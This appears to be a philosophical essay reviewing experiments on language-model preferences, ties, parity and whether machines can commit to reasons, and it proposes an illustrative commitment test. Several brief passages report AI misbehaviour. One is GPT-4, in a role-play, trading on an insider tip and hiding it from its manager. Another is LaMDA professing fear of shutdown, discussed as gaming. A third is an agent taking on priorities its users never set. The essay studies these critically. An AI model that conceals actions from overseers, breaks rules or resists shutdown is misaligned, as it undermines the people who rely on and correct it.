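Most experiments on machine choice test whether a model's choices reveal a ranking of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that larger language models' choices fit a single ranking better, and concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. Researchers have done much less work on what a model does when no ranking settles the choice, which is when Chang thinks agents can create reasons.

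### The revealed-preference test

The search for a ranking comes from economics. Economists can't observe what a shopper values, but they can check whether her purchases are consistent with her having a ranking. Suppose she has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. When meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. When the prices are swapped, she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. At the original prices, the second basket would have cost only 80 points, so she seems to prefer the first. At the new prices, the first basket would have cost only 80, so she seems to prefer the second. No ranking on which more food is better fits both purchases.

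Economists score such contradictions by the share of the budget they have to disregard to make the contradiction disappear. Here that share is 20%, so the shopper scores 0.8. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each of four domains, the model made choices under 25 budgets with random prices, and the researchers ran every set 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States. To check that the test was hard to pass by chance, they simulated shoppers who chose at random, and 99.9% contradicted themselves.

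| What the points buy | People | GPT, standard wording | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT was more consistent than people under the standard wording, which gave the number of units that one point would buy. When the researchers gave the number of points that one unit cost, GPT's consistency scores fell, although the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell when it chose from a list of 11 baskets. People's scores dropped in some of these conditions too, but by less. The experiment therefore shows that GPT could make consistent choices under favourable conditions, but it is poor evidence of a stable preference.

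A program could also get a perfect score of 1, at any prices, simply by always spending half its points on each commodity. It would pass another check that Chen and colleagues used, because it would buy relatively less of whatever became more expensive. Passing both checks would not show that the program cared about meat or tomatoes.

The revealed-preference test allows for indifference, since a shopper who values two baskets equally may take either. But it counts gaps in her preferences as mistakes. When the shopper bought her first basket, she could have had the second one plus 20 points' worth of extra food. If the two baskets are on a par, that extra food may not make the second one better. Turning it down would then not be irrational, but she would still score only 0.8.

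### Rational, human-like or other

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. They asked each model every question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational ones, typical human errors, and everything else. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation or older, so the results may not hold for current ones.

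Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences. Larger and newer models tended to give more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers slightly more rational. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like.

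This can be reconciled with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models conform more closely to expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The psychologists' questions were designed to make people violate that theory, whereas Mazeika and colleagues mostly used ordinary gambles, so a model could easily do well on one set of questions and badly on the other.

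One question shows how Bini and colleagues sort answers when the options have equal expected value. Someone who has just received $1,000 can take another $500 or an even chance of another $1,000. In a separate case, someone who has just received $2,000 can give up $500 or take an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases she can end up with $1,500 for sure, or with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure thing in the first case and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count it as rational to take the sure thing both times.

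But an agent that cared only about the average amount of money would be indifferent in both cases. If it tossed a coin each time, the experiment would classify it as rational a quarter of the time, as human-like a quarter of the time, and as "other" half the time. The experiment gives evidence about whether models follow a theory of rational choice, but it can't distinguish an agent that makes a mistake from one that picks between options it values equally.

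### What forced choices hide

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. Then they fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average value and a spread. Under this model, choices are more predictable between outcomes whose values are further apart.

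In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). The values also predicted some of the models' free-form answers. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest value over 60% of the time. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings barely changed when the researchers reworded the question, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. These results are much better evidence of stable preferences than GPT-3.5-Turbo's budget choices.

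Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete. Their prompt didn't let the models decline to rank two outcomes, so this decisiveness is not good evidence of completeness.

The most interesting results for our purposes concern pairs on which models were not decisive, sometimes giving the same letter whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, and it also made their statistical model fit the rest of the choices better.

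This looks a lot like picking. GPT-4o had no consistent preference between the car and the $3,000, and a habit unrelated to either determined its answer, as when a shopper takes the nearest can. But the example can't show whether the options were equal for GPT-4o or on a par, because going from $3,000 to $10,000 is not a small improvement. If it had kept answering "A" at $3,050, that would suggest a gap, unless its habit of answering "A" was strong enough to outweigh a difference of $50. Researchers could check by offering it a choice between $3,000 and $3,050. If it took the larger sum in both orders, then $50 was enough to overcome the habit, and something else would have to explain why the extra $50 made no difference against the car.

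Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) followed up by comparing a four-point scale, which forced the model to favour some lives over others, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but the scores were much more uniform on the five-point scale.

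So at least some of the apparent preferences depend on forcing the model to choose. But developers train models not to rank nationalities, so a model might choose the neutral midpoint because that is the acceptable answer. The midpoint also meant that the lives were equally valuable, so the scale had no answer for options that are on a par or incomparable.

### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that inconsistent choices can come from several rankings that are each consistent. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every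 pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

Suppose a model has a single ranking but makes noisy choices, picking A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. It should then pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A is even further ahead of C than B is. The models violated this requirement significantly in nearly every task, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

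Mazeika and colleagues found far less inconsistency, probably for several reasons. Chawla and colleagues' test is stricter, because a model can break their pattern without producing an outright cycle. They also used smaller models than the largest ones in Mazeika and colleagues' study. And models can presumably choose more consistently between saving a child and receiving a parrot than between two mediocre jokes.

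Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that draws one of several rankings and chooses according to it. They added some probability of choosing at random, because language models often refuse to choose in difficult moral cases or say that they are picking randomly. This mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices, only one for Gemma 4 31B's, and about 2.6 for the answers people had given in an earlier experiment. Gemma's choices on the jokes took about three.

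This resembles Rabinowicz's account of parity, on which several ways of ranking the options are permissible. But the factual tasks are a reason for caution. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's judgements about which cities are bigger, and nobody thinks that the populations of two cities are on a par. The model may have relied on different clues, such as a city's fame, on different occasions, and the same could be true of its moral judgements. The fitting method also became less reliable in simulations with five rankings. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models choose as if they had several rankings, and they mention other possible sources of the pattern, including noise that isn't independent across options.

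Choices between a single pair of options also cannot reveal a gap. In the earlier numerical example, a system that drew one of the permissible weights at random would choose A over B half the time, but so could a system with one noisy ranking. The evidence for several rankings comes from how choices among three or more options relate to one another.

Even if a model has several rankings, drawing a new one each time is picking. An agent who had committed to one ranking would keep using it, at least for a while. These experiments couldn't have detected such commitment, because they combine separate answers to the same questions, and a model that carries nothing over between answers has no chance to stick with a ranking. The results are therefore evidence about stable preference and perhaps about picking, but they show very little about whether models can commit.

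### Can models notice that nothing settles the choice?

Wang complains that behavioural studies of language models assume that every two options are either ranked or equal. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) avoid this assumption in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B a description of someone's preferences and asked questions that the description didn't always answer. They asked each type of question 30 times.

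Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to dates. This ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. But on almost all questions of this kind, the four models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. Only a few answers mentioned that this was an assumption. Even when the models got credit for saying so, they did much worse on questions the ranking left open than on those it settled.

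The results were more mixed when the models had to work out from a list of comparisons whether someone preferred one item to another. Claude and Gemini tended to give a definite answer even when the comparisons didn't settle the question. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped before finding a chain of comparisons that did settle it, and so called too many questions open. This is partly why they did well on the questions that were in fact open.

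The models detected more of the gaps when the researchers added "there is not enough information to decide" as an option. On the questions about lists of comparisons, this helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that option even when the question had a definite answer. So a model's answering "neither" when a prompt offers the word is evidence that it can recognise ties only if it doesn't also give that answer when there is no tie.

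These results are the most relevant to whether machines can recognise a tie, and they aren't encouraging. But the preferences were somebody else's, and the gaps were in what the models knew about them. The person in the example may clearly prefer one bundle to the other. How well a model notices missing information therefore doesn't show whether its own preferences have gaps.

### Does choosing change what an agent favours?

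If agents can create reasons by committing, we might expect them to favour an option more after choosing it. Psychologists have looked for this effect in people since the 1950s. In the standard free-choice experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate all the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

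Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that ratings can spread apart after a choice even if choosing changes nothing. Suppose a woman rates two kettles 5 each, but her ratings are imprecise and she really likes one at 5.4 and the other at 4.6. She will probably choose the one she likes more. If she rates them again, her new ratings will on average be 0.8 apart, although her feelings about the kettles haven't changed. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed. To test for this, Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before choosing, and the ratings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice. In 2021, Enisman and colleagues reviewed experiments that avoid this problem and still found that choosing has some effect on preferences, so the objection weakens the older evidence but doesn't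 account for the whole effect.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether something similar happens in GPT-4o, using the induced-compliance procedure rather than the free-choice experiment. In this procedure, as Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) explains, researchers gently push people to argue for something they don't believe and then check whether their opinions have changed. In two preregistered studies, GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its later evaluation of him moved in the direction of the essay. The change was much larger when the prompt gave it the impression that it could choose which essay to write.

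Chen and Risen's objection has less force here because GPT-4o had only an illusion of choice, so its essay wasn't a good sign of what it thought of Putin beforehand. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that a language model's output depends on the text already in the conversation, and praise for a politician makes more praise likely. This doesn't obviously explain why apparent choice made the change larger.

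Results from people make the effect of choice on GPT-4o more puzzling. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral one, but emphasising that they were free to refuse made no significant difference. GPT-4o therefore showed the textbook effect of choice more clearly than the human participants did. It may have learned from its training text how people are supposed to react when they choose freely. Lehr and colleagues leave open how closely the process resembles attitude change in people.

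The experiment doesn't test commitment in Chang's sense. GPT-4o didn't face a tie, and nothing suggests that it wrote the essay because it had willed some feature of Putin to be a reason. If its attitude did change, that was a side effect of writing. A person whose attitude changes this way may gain new desires and so new given reasons, but Chang's created reasons are supposed to come directly from the will.

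### Preferences in words and in behaviour

A model asked to choose between cars doesn't receive the one it picks, so Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The models moved around a virtual environment and selected topics of conversation, and the researchers added costs and rewards to see whether the models' behaviour changed. What the models said often matched what they did, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. Their answers to a questionnaire about wellbeing changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't have mattered.

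When a model's words and behaviour show the same preference, that is better evidence of a stable preference than a series of forced answers, especially if the model will give something up to act on it. But training could easily have produced that preference, in which case it would be at most a source of given reasons. It would be evidence about commitment only if the model had started out with no preference between the topics.

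In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) of the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model can recognise its own output. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also planted a representation of that word in the model's internal activity before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented an explanation for it.

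This suggests that the model was checking the word against its own earlier state, not just judging whether the word fitted the sentence. Something like this check may be necessary for commitment, since an agent who couldn't tell her own decisions from other people's interference would have trouble standing behind her decisions. However, the check can easily go wrong, since Lindsey had both chosen the word and planted the intention that led the model to accept it.

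## What would show that a system creates reasons?

A test result is evidence that a system has some capacity only if the result is more likely when the system has the capacity than when it lacks it. Psychologists who study animals have tests that meet this standard. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it values the food, or only out of habit. If experimenters make the food unattractive, a rat that valued the food should press less, while a rat acting from habit should keep pressing. Dung mentions that researchers already use this method, called outcome devaluation, to study how animals control their behaviour.

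A likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. It is the probability of the result if the capacity is present, divided by its probability if the capacity is absent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the systems that can commit to something would pass a certain test, but so would 60% of the systems that can't. The ratio for a pass is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5, so someone who gave a system a 10% chance of having the capacity should raise her estimate to about 14% after a pass. A fail would be stronger evidence. Its ratio is 10% divided by 40%, or 0.25, which should lower her estimate from 10% to about 3%.

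Suppose only 9% of the systems without the capacity could pass. The ratio for a pass would then be 10, so a pass would raise her estimate to about 53%. Repeating the easier test wouldn't make up the difference, because whatever lets a system pass without the capacity will probably let it pass again.

Real tests can have very low likelihood ratios. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, cites a 2024 experiment in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time after conversing with it, and real people to be human 67% of the time. A verdict of "human" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

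### What a single choice can't show

Wang imagines choosing a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, found the two incommensurable and picked one, or found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. Anyone who sees only where he goes can't tell which of these happened. Wang raises this as a problem for developers who train machines on people's choices, but it also applies to people who study the choices of machines. Chang's view adds another possibility, that he willed some feature of Lisbon to be a reason.

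Asking directly is a weak test. Wang considers letting survey respondents answer "incommensurable" as well as "equal", but thinks most couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Language models can use the word fluently, so we learn little from a model's use of it.

A series of choices is more informative. If small improvements to either option leave an agent undecided, that is evidence that it didn't consider the options equal. Wang says that choices alone can't clearly separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. His claim is more convincing for uncertainty than for equality, since a buyer who doesn't know which of two houses has damp will also stay undecided after a small price cut. Researchers could offer her a survey of both houses for a small fee. If she thinks she is missing a fact, she may well pay, whereas a buyer who is sure that neither house is better has nothing to gain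 from the survey. But this test won't help if she is unsure how much a garden matters, because a surveyor can't tell her that.

### An illustrative test

The following test is an invented illustration of what it would take to find commitment in a machine. An AI agent with a memory plans public spaces for a town. It can build a walled garden, which scores 8 for quiet and 4 for company, or a market square, which scores 4 for quiet and 8 for company. As in the earlier numerical example, any weight on quiet from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, so neither option is better. The test has five stages:

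1. Establish the tie. The researchers improve the garden slightly, then the square instead, and present the options in both orders. Neither improvement should settle the choice, although the agent should reliably prefer an improved garden to the original one.
2. Let the agent settle the choice. Suppose it takes the garden and gives its quiet as the reason.
3. Improve the square, at first slightly and then a lot. The researchers do this before the agent has spent any money or told anyone its decision, so that nobody is relying on the garden yet.
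4. Pose new choices in which quiet matters but the garden doesn't, such as where to run a bus route in another town.
5. Restore the agent to the state it was in before it settled the choice, and run the test again many times.

Four kinds of agent would then behave differently. Suppose that in the last two, settling on the garden adds 3 to its value.

| Agent | Square improves slightly | Square scores 11 for company | Bus route elsewhere | Reruns in which it takes the square |
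|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker | takes either | takes the square | no extra weight on quiet | nothing else changes |
| Plan-keeper | keeps the garden | reconsiders and takes the square | no extra weight on quiet | keeps the square instead |
| Agent whose preference has shifted | keeps the garden | keeps the garden | extra weight on quiet | extra weight on company |
| Reason-creator | keeps the garden | takes the square | extra weight on quiet if its other reasons leave the choice open | extra weight on company under the same condition |

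The hardest agents to tell apart are the one that now likes quiet more and the one that has made quiet a reason. Chang's rule that given reasons come first can separate them. Once the square scores above 10 for company, the reason-creator's given reasons favour the square, and its commitment can't overturn them. A stronger liking for quiet is itself a source of given reasons, so the agent whose preference has shifted still has most reason to build the garden until the square scores about 11.7, and the square doesn't win under every weight until it scores more than 17.5.

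The reruns address a problem with the free-choice experiments on people, where a choice may reveal an existing liking. If the agent takes the garden in every rerun, it probably leaned that way from the start and the first stage missed it. If it takes the garden in half of them, and its later choices follow whichever option it took, then making the choice affected what it did afterwards.

A negative result at the fourth stage would be weak evidence against commitment, because someone can put herself behind quiet as a reason to build this garden without coming to care more about quiet elsewhere. The stage is useful mainly because a picker or a plan-keeper would not be expected to pass it.

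### How to pass without committing

A short program could produce everything in the reason-creator's row. Whenever its ranking left a choice open, it would pick a relevant feature at random, store a bonus for that feature, and use the bonus only in choices that the ranking didn't settle. Chang would say that the program hasn't put itself behind anything. But if this isn't commitment, then commitment requires something that the test doesn't measure.

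Policies cause a similar problem. Bratman's planner might adopt a policy of giving quiet more weight whenever her other reasons run out. She would do what the reason-creator does at every stage, but Chang denies that a policy creates a reason.

Agents built on language models can pass even more easily. Once the agent's memory contains a note that it chose the garden for its quiet, the model may favour quiet simply because that continues the text well. Researchers could test this by giving the same note to a copy of the agent that never faced the choice. If the copy behaves in the same way, making the choice had no effect beyond that of reading the note.

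That result wouldn't quite refute the claim that the agent had committed. A forgetful person might record her commitments in a diary and be fooled by a forged entry. But she would have made her genuine commitments before writing them down, and researchers would need to show that the machine had done the same.

Leaving out the note creates a different difficulty. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only that it is done. Several questions later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. This answer doesn't show that the model had been keeping 7 in mind. If researchers repeat the game with random sampling turned off until the final answer and turned on for that answer, the model's state is identical in every game up to that point. Yet it may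 answer 7 in one game and 3 in another, so no game can have had its own secret number before the final answer.

Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Researchers can make the same mistake about reasons. If someone asks the agent next week why it built the garden, it may give an excellent explanation about quiet that it composed in response to the question. Researchers could guard against this by letting the agent record its reason at the time, but they would then risk measuring the effect of the record.

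If the restored agent is a language model with fixed parameters and the same preceding text, a random draw must have led it to the garden in one run and the square in another. This doesn't rule out commitment, since on Chang's view no reason guides a commitment. But any commitment would then have to consist in what the agent does with the result of the draw.

### The gaming problem

Human writing is full of people who stand by a cause, a partner or a craft, so a model trained on it has plenty of examples of commitment to imitate. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss a similar problem for sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay reprinted in York University's YFile (2023). They begin with LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it had a deep fear of being turned off. Such a statement from a person is evidence of fear, but LaMDA could have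 produced it without feeling anything, because its training data contained a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable.

Andrews and Birch call this gaming, and stress that a system can do it without intending to deceive anyone. They also warn that publishing a test can spoil it. They describe a model that is asked for soldering-iron advertisements and breaks off to plead for recognition, and they point out that their own essay will end up in some model's training data. A published test for commitment would end up there too.

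Behavioural tests can also mislead. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press on it too hard. The robot only has to map pressure to an expression, so the face is no evidence of pain. Animals don't raise this worry, because nobody thinks a crab tends a wound because it learned from human writing that this would impress people.

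Gaming may do less damage to tests of commitment than to tests of sentience. The robotic patient shows that a system can have the outward signs of pain without being in pain. But if an agent imitates someone committed to quiet in every choice it makes for years, it does give quiet more weight. If commitment consists in how a consideration affects later decisions, imitation that thorough might be commitment. If commitment requires an inner point of view, as Keshet thinks, gaming is as serious a problem for tests of commitment as for tests of sentience.

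### Whose objective is it?

If the agent's instructions had described it as a planner who loves tranquil places, its choice of the garden would mainly be evidence that it follows instructions. Shkolnikov makes a similar criticism of an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then avoided disclosing this to its manager. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, although it didn't tell the model to lie. Changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script that somebody else wrote.

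Researchers can rewrite a prompt and see whether the agent's choices change with it. Training is harder to rule out as the source of those choices. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because training imposes values on the systems and they can't critically revise them. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) add that operators mostly set AI agents' final goals, whereas natural agents also form and change their own.

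Commitment is compatible with an outside origin such as training, but training could also offer a rival explanation of the test results. If training had given the agent a leaning towards quiet that appeared only in close choices, the first stage might miss it. The reruns would help, because an agent with that leaning should choose the garden more often than the square. They would help less if training had taught the agent to be consistent with whatever it had just done. It would then favour quiet after choosing the garden and company after choosing the square, and both patterns would come from a habit its developers had given it.

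### Looking inside

Andrews and Birch conclude that researchers should look for deep features of a system's design that it cannot game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. Wong thinks researchers need to combine evidence about behaviour with evidence about design. People attribute agency far too readily based on behaviour, even to geometric shapes moving on a screen. But people who start from the design of a familiar agent, such as a healthy adult human, may wrongly exclude agents that work differently.

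*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) checks what models say about their own sentience against their internal activity. It covers models from three families, with between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters. The models tended to deny being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect what a model believes indicated that the denials were sincere. This makes it less likely that the models were concealing a belief in their own sentience, though it doesn't show that such a belief would have been false.

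Researchers could look for commitment in a similar way. They could check whether the agent's internal activity begins to give quiet more weight when it settles on the garden, before it has written anything about quiet. They could then suppress that change and see whether its later choices revert. If the choices revert, the change was a cause of them, and the agent's account of itself would be more than an explanation made up afterward. Comparing the agent with the copy that only read the note would show whether making the choice changes internal activity differently from reading about it.

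None of this would identify an act of will. To recognise one in a machine, researchers would need to know what willing consists in, and Chang leaves that largely undefined. Andrews and Birch describe the same obstacle in the study of consciousness, where scientists have built their theories on evidence from humans and can't tell which human features are essential. They hope to overcome it by comparing animals that evolved sentience independently, such as octopuses and crabs. This method is less clearly suited to commitment, because nobody has identified another species that definitely commits to things in Chang's sense.

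### Treating something as a reason

Suppose an agent passes every stage, the copy with the forged note fails, and researchers find the internal changes they were looking for. This would show that the agent treats quiet as a reason because it settled on quiet, but not that quiet is now a reason for it to build the garden.

The same is true of people. The woman who joined the circus would behave the same way whether or not her commitment gave her more reason to join. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and we have to decide between Chang and her critics by philosophical argument rather than by observing the woman further.

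A test could still support a conditional conclusion. If commitment creates reasons for people, and a machine commits in the same way, then the machine's commitment creates reasons for it too, unless some other difference between people and the machine matters. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, but anyone who thinks it makes the difference should explain why a person's commitment creates a reason partly because she is conscious. Chang's account of grounding doesn't explain this.

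### Moral consideration, responsibility and delegation

How much evidence we need also depends on what we want to decide. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems might soon deserve moral consideration, either because they are conscious or because they have "robust agency". Robust agency involves pursuing goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and a system could do this without ever creating a reason at a tie. Failing the commitment test would therefore be weak evidence that a system lacks robust agency.

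Formosa and colleagues disagree that agency could be enough for moral consideration. They think that only a conscious being can be a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong, but that a future system might be a moral agent, with duties of its own, without being conscious. If they are right, even the best evidence of commitment would not support giving a machine moral consideration. The case of animals suggests that the capacity for commitment isn't necessary either. UK law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, and the evidence that changed people's minds was about pain.

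Being morally responsible requires different abilities from creating reasons. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts on purpose, but nobody blames it, because it isn't subject to moral requirements. On the standard view they describe, a morally responsible agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must know enough about right and wrong to recognise what morality requires. A commitment test checks neither directly. An agent could commit itself to quiet without understanding that flooding a neighbour's house to get it would be wrong. And a person who lies for money is to blame even if she has never created a reason, since her given reasons already counted against lying.

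Deciding whether to delegate to an agent requires more ordinary evidence. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every action. But the more an agent decides for itself, the less control people keep. Before relying on an agent, they need to know whether it does its job, stays within its limits and tells them about the choices they want to make themselves. A long record of good work can show this without settling whether the agent has a will.

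Evidence that a system makes commitments might even be a reason not to delegate to it. The town asked for one public space. If the planning agent now gives extra weight to quietness when it plans bus routes elsewhere, it has acquired a priority that none of its users gave it. They might prefer an agent that picks between the garden and the square without letting the choice affect later plans, or one that asks them to choose.

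### A test that many people would fail

No human could take the whole test, because nobody can put a person back into an earlier state. Many people would fail the rest of it. Someone who drifts into a career and sticks with it would look like a plan-keeper. Young children might show only strong likings, and perhaps every other animal would fail. Wong worries about standards modelled on healthy adult humans, and this one might exclude many healthy adults too.

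Dung's account of agency, which rates agents on five separate dimensions, suggests a better way to treat a poor result. A person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes scores low on the ability to affect the world directly, but she is still an agent and can score highly on the other four dimensions. Likewise, a system's failure to commit at a tie could count as one low score without lowering its others.

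The test could still be useful to someone looking for this capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only 20% of the agents who can commit would pass, since most would pick or drift during the test. Suppose also that 2% of the agents who can't commit would pass anyway. A pass would again raise a 10% estimate to about 53%, but a fail would lower it only to about 8%.
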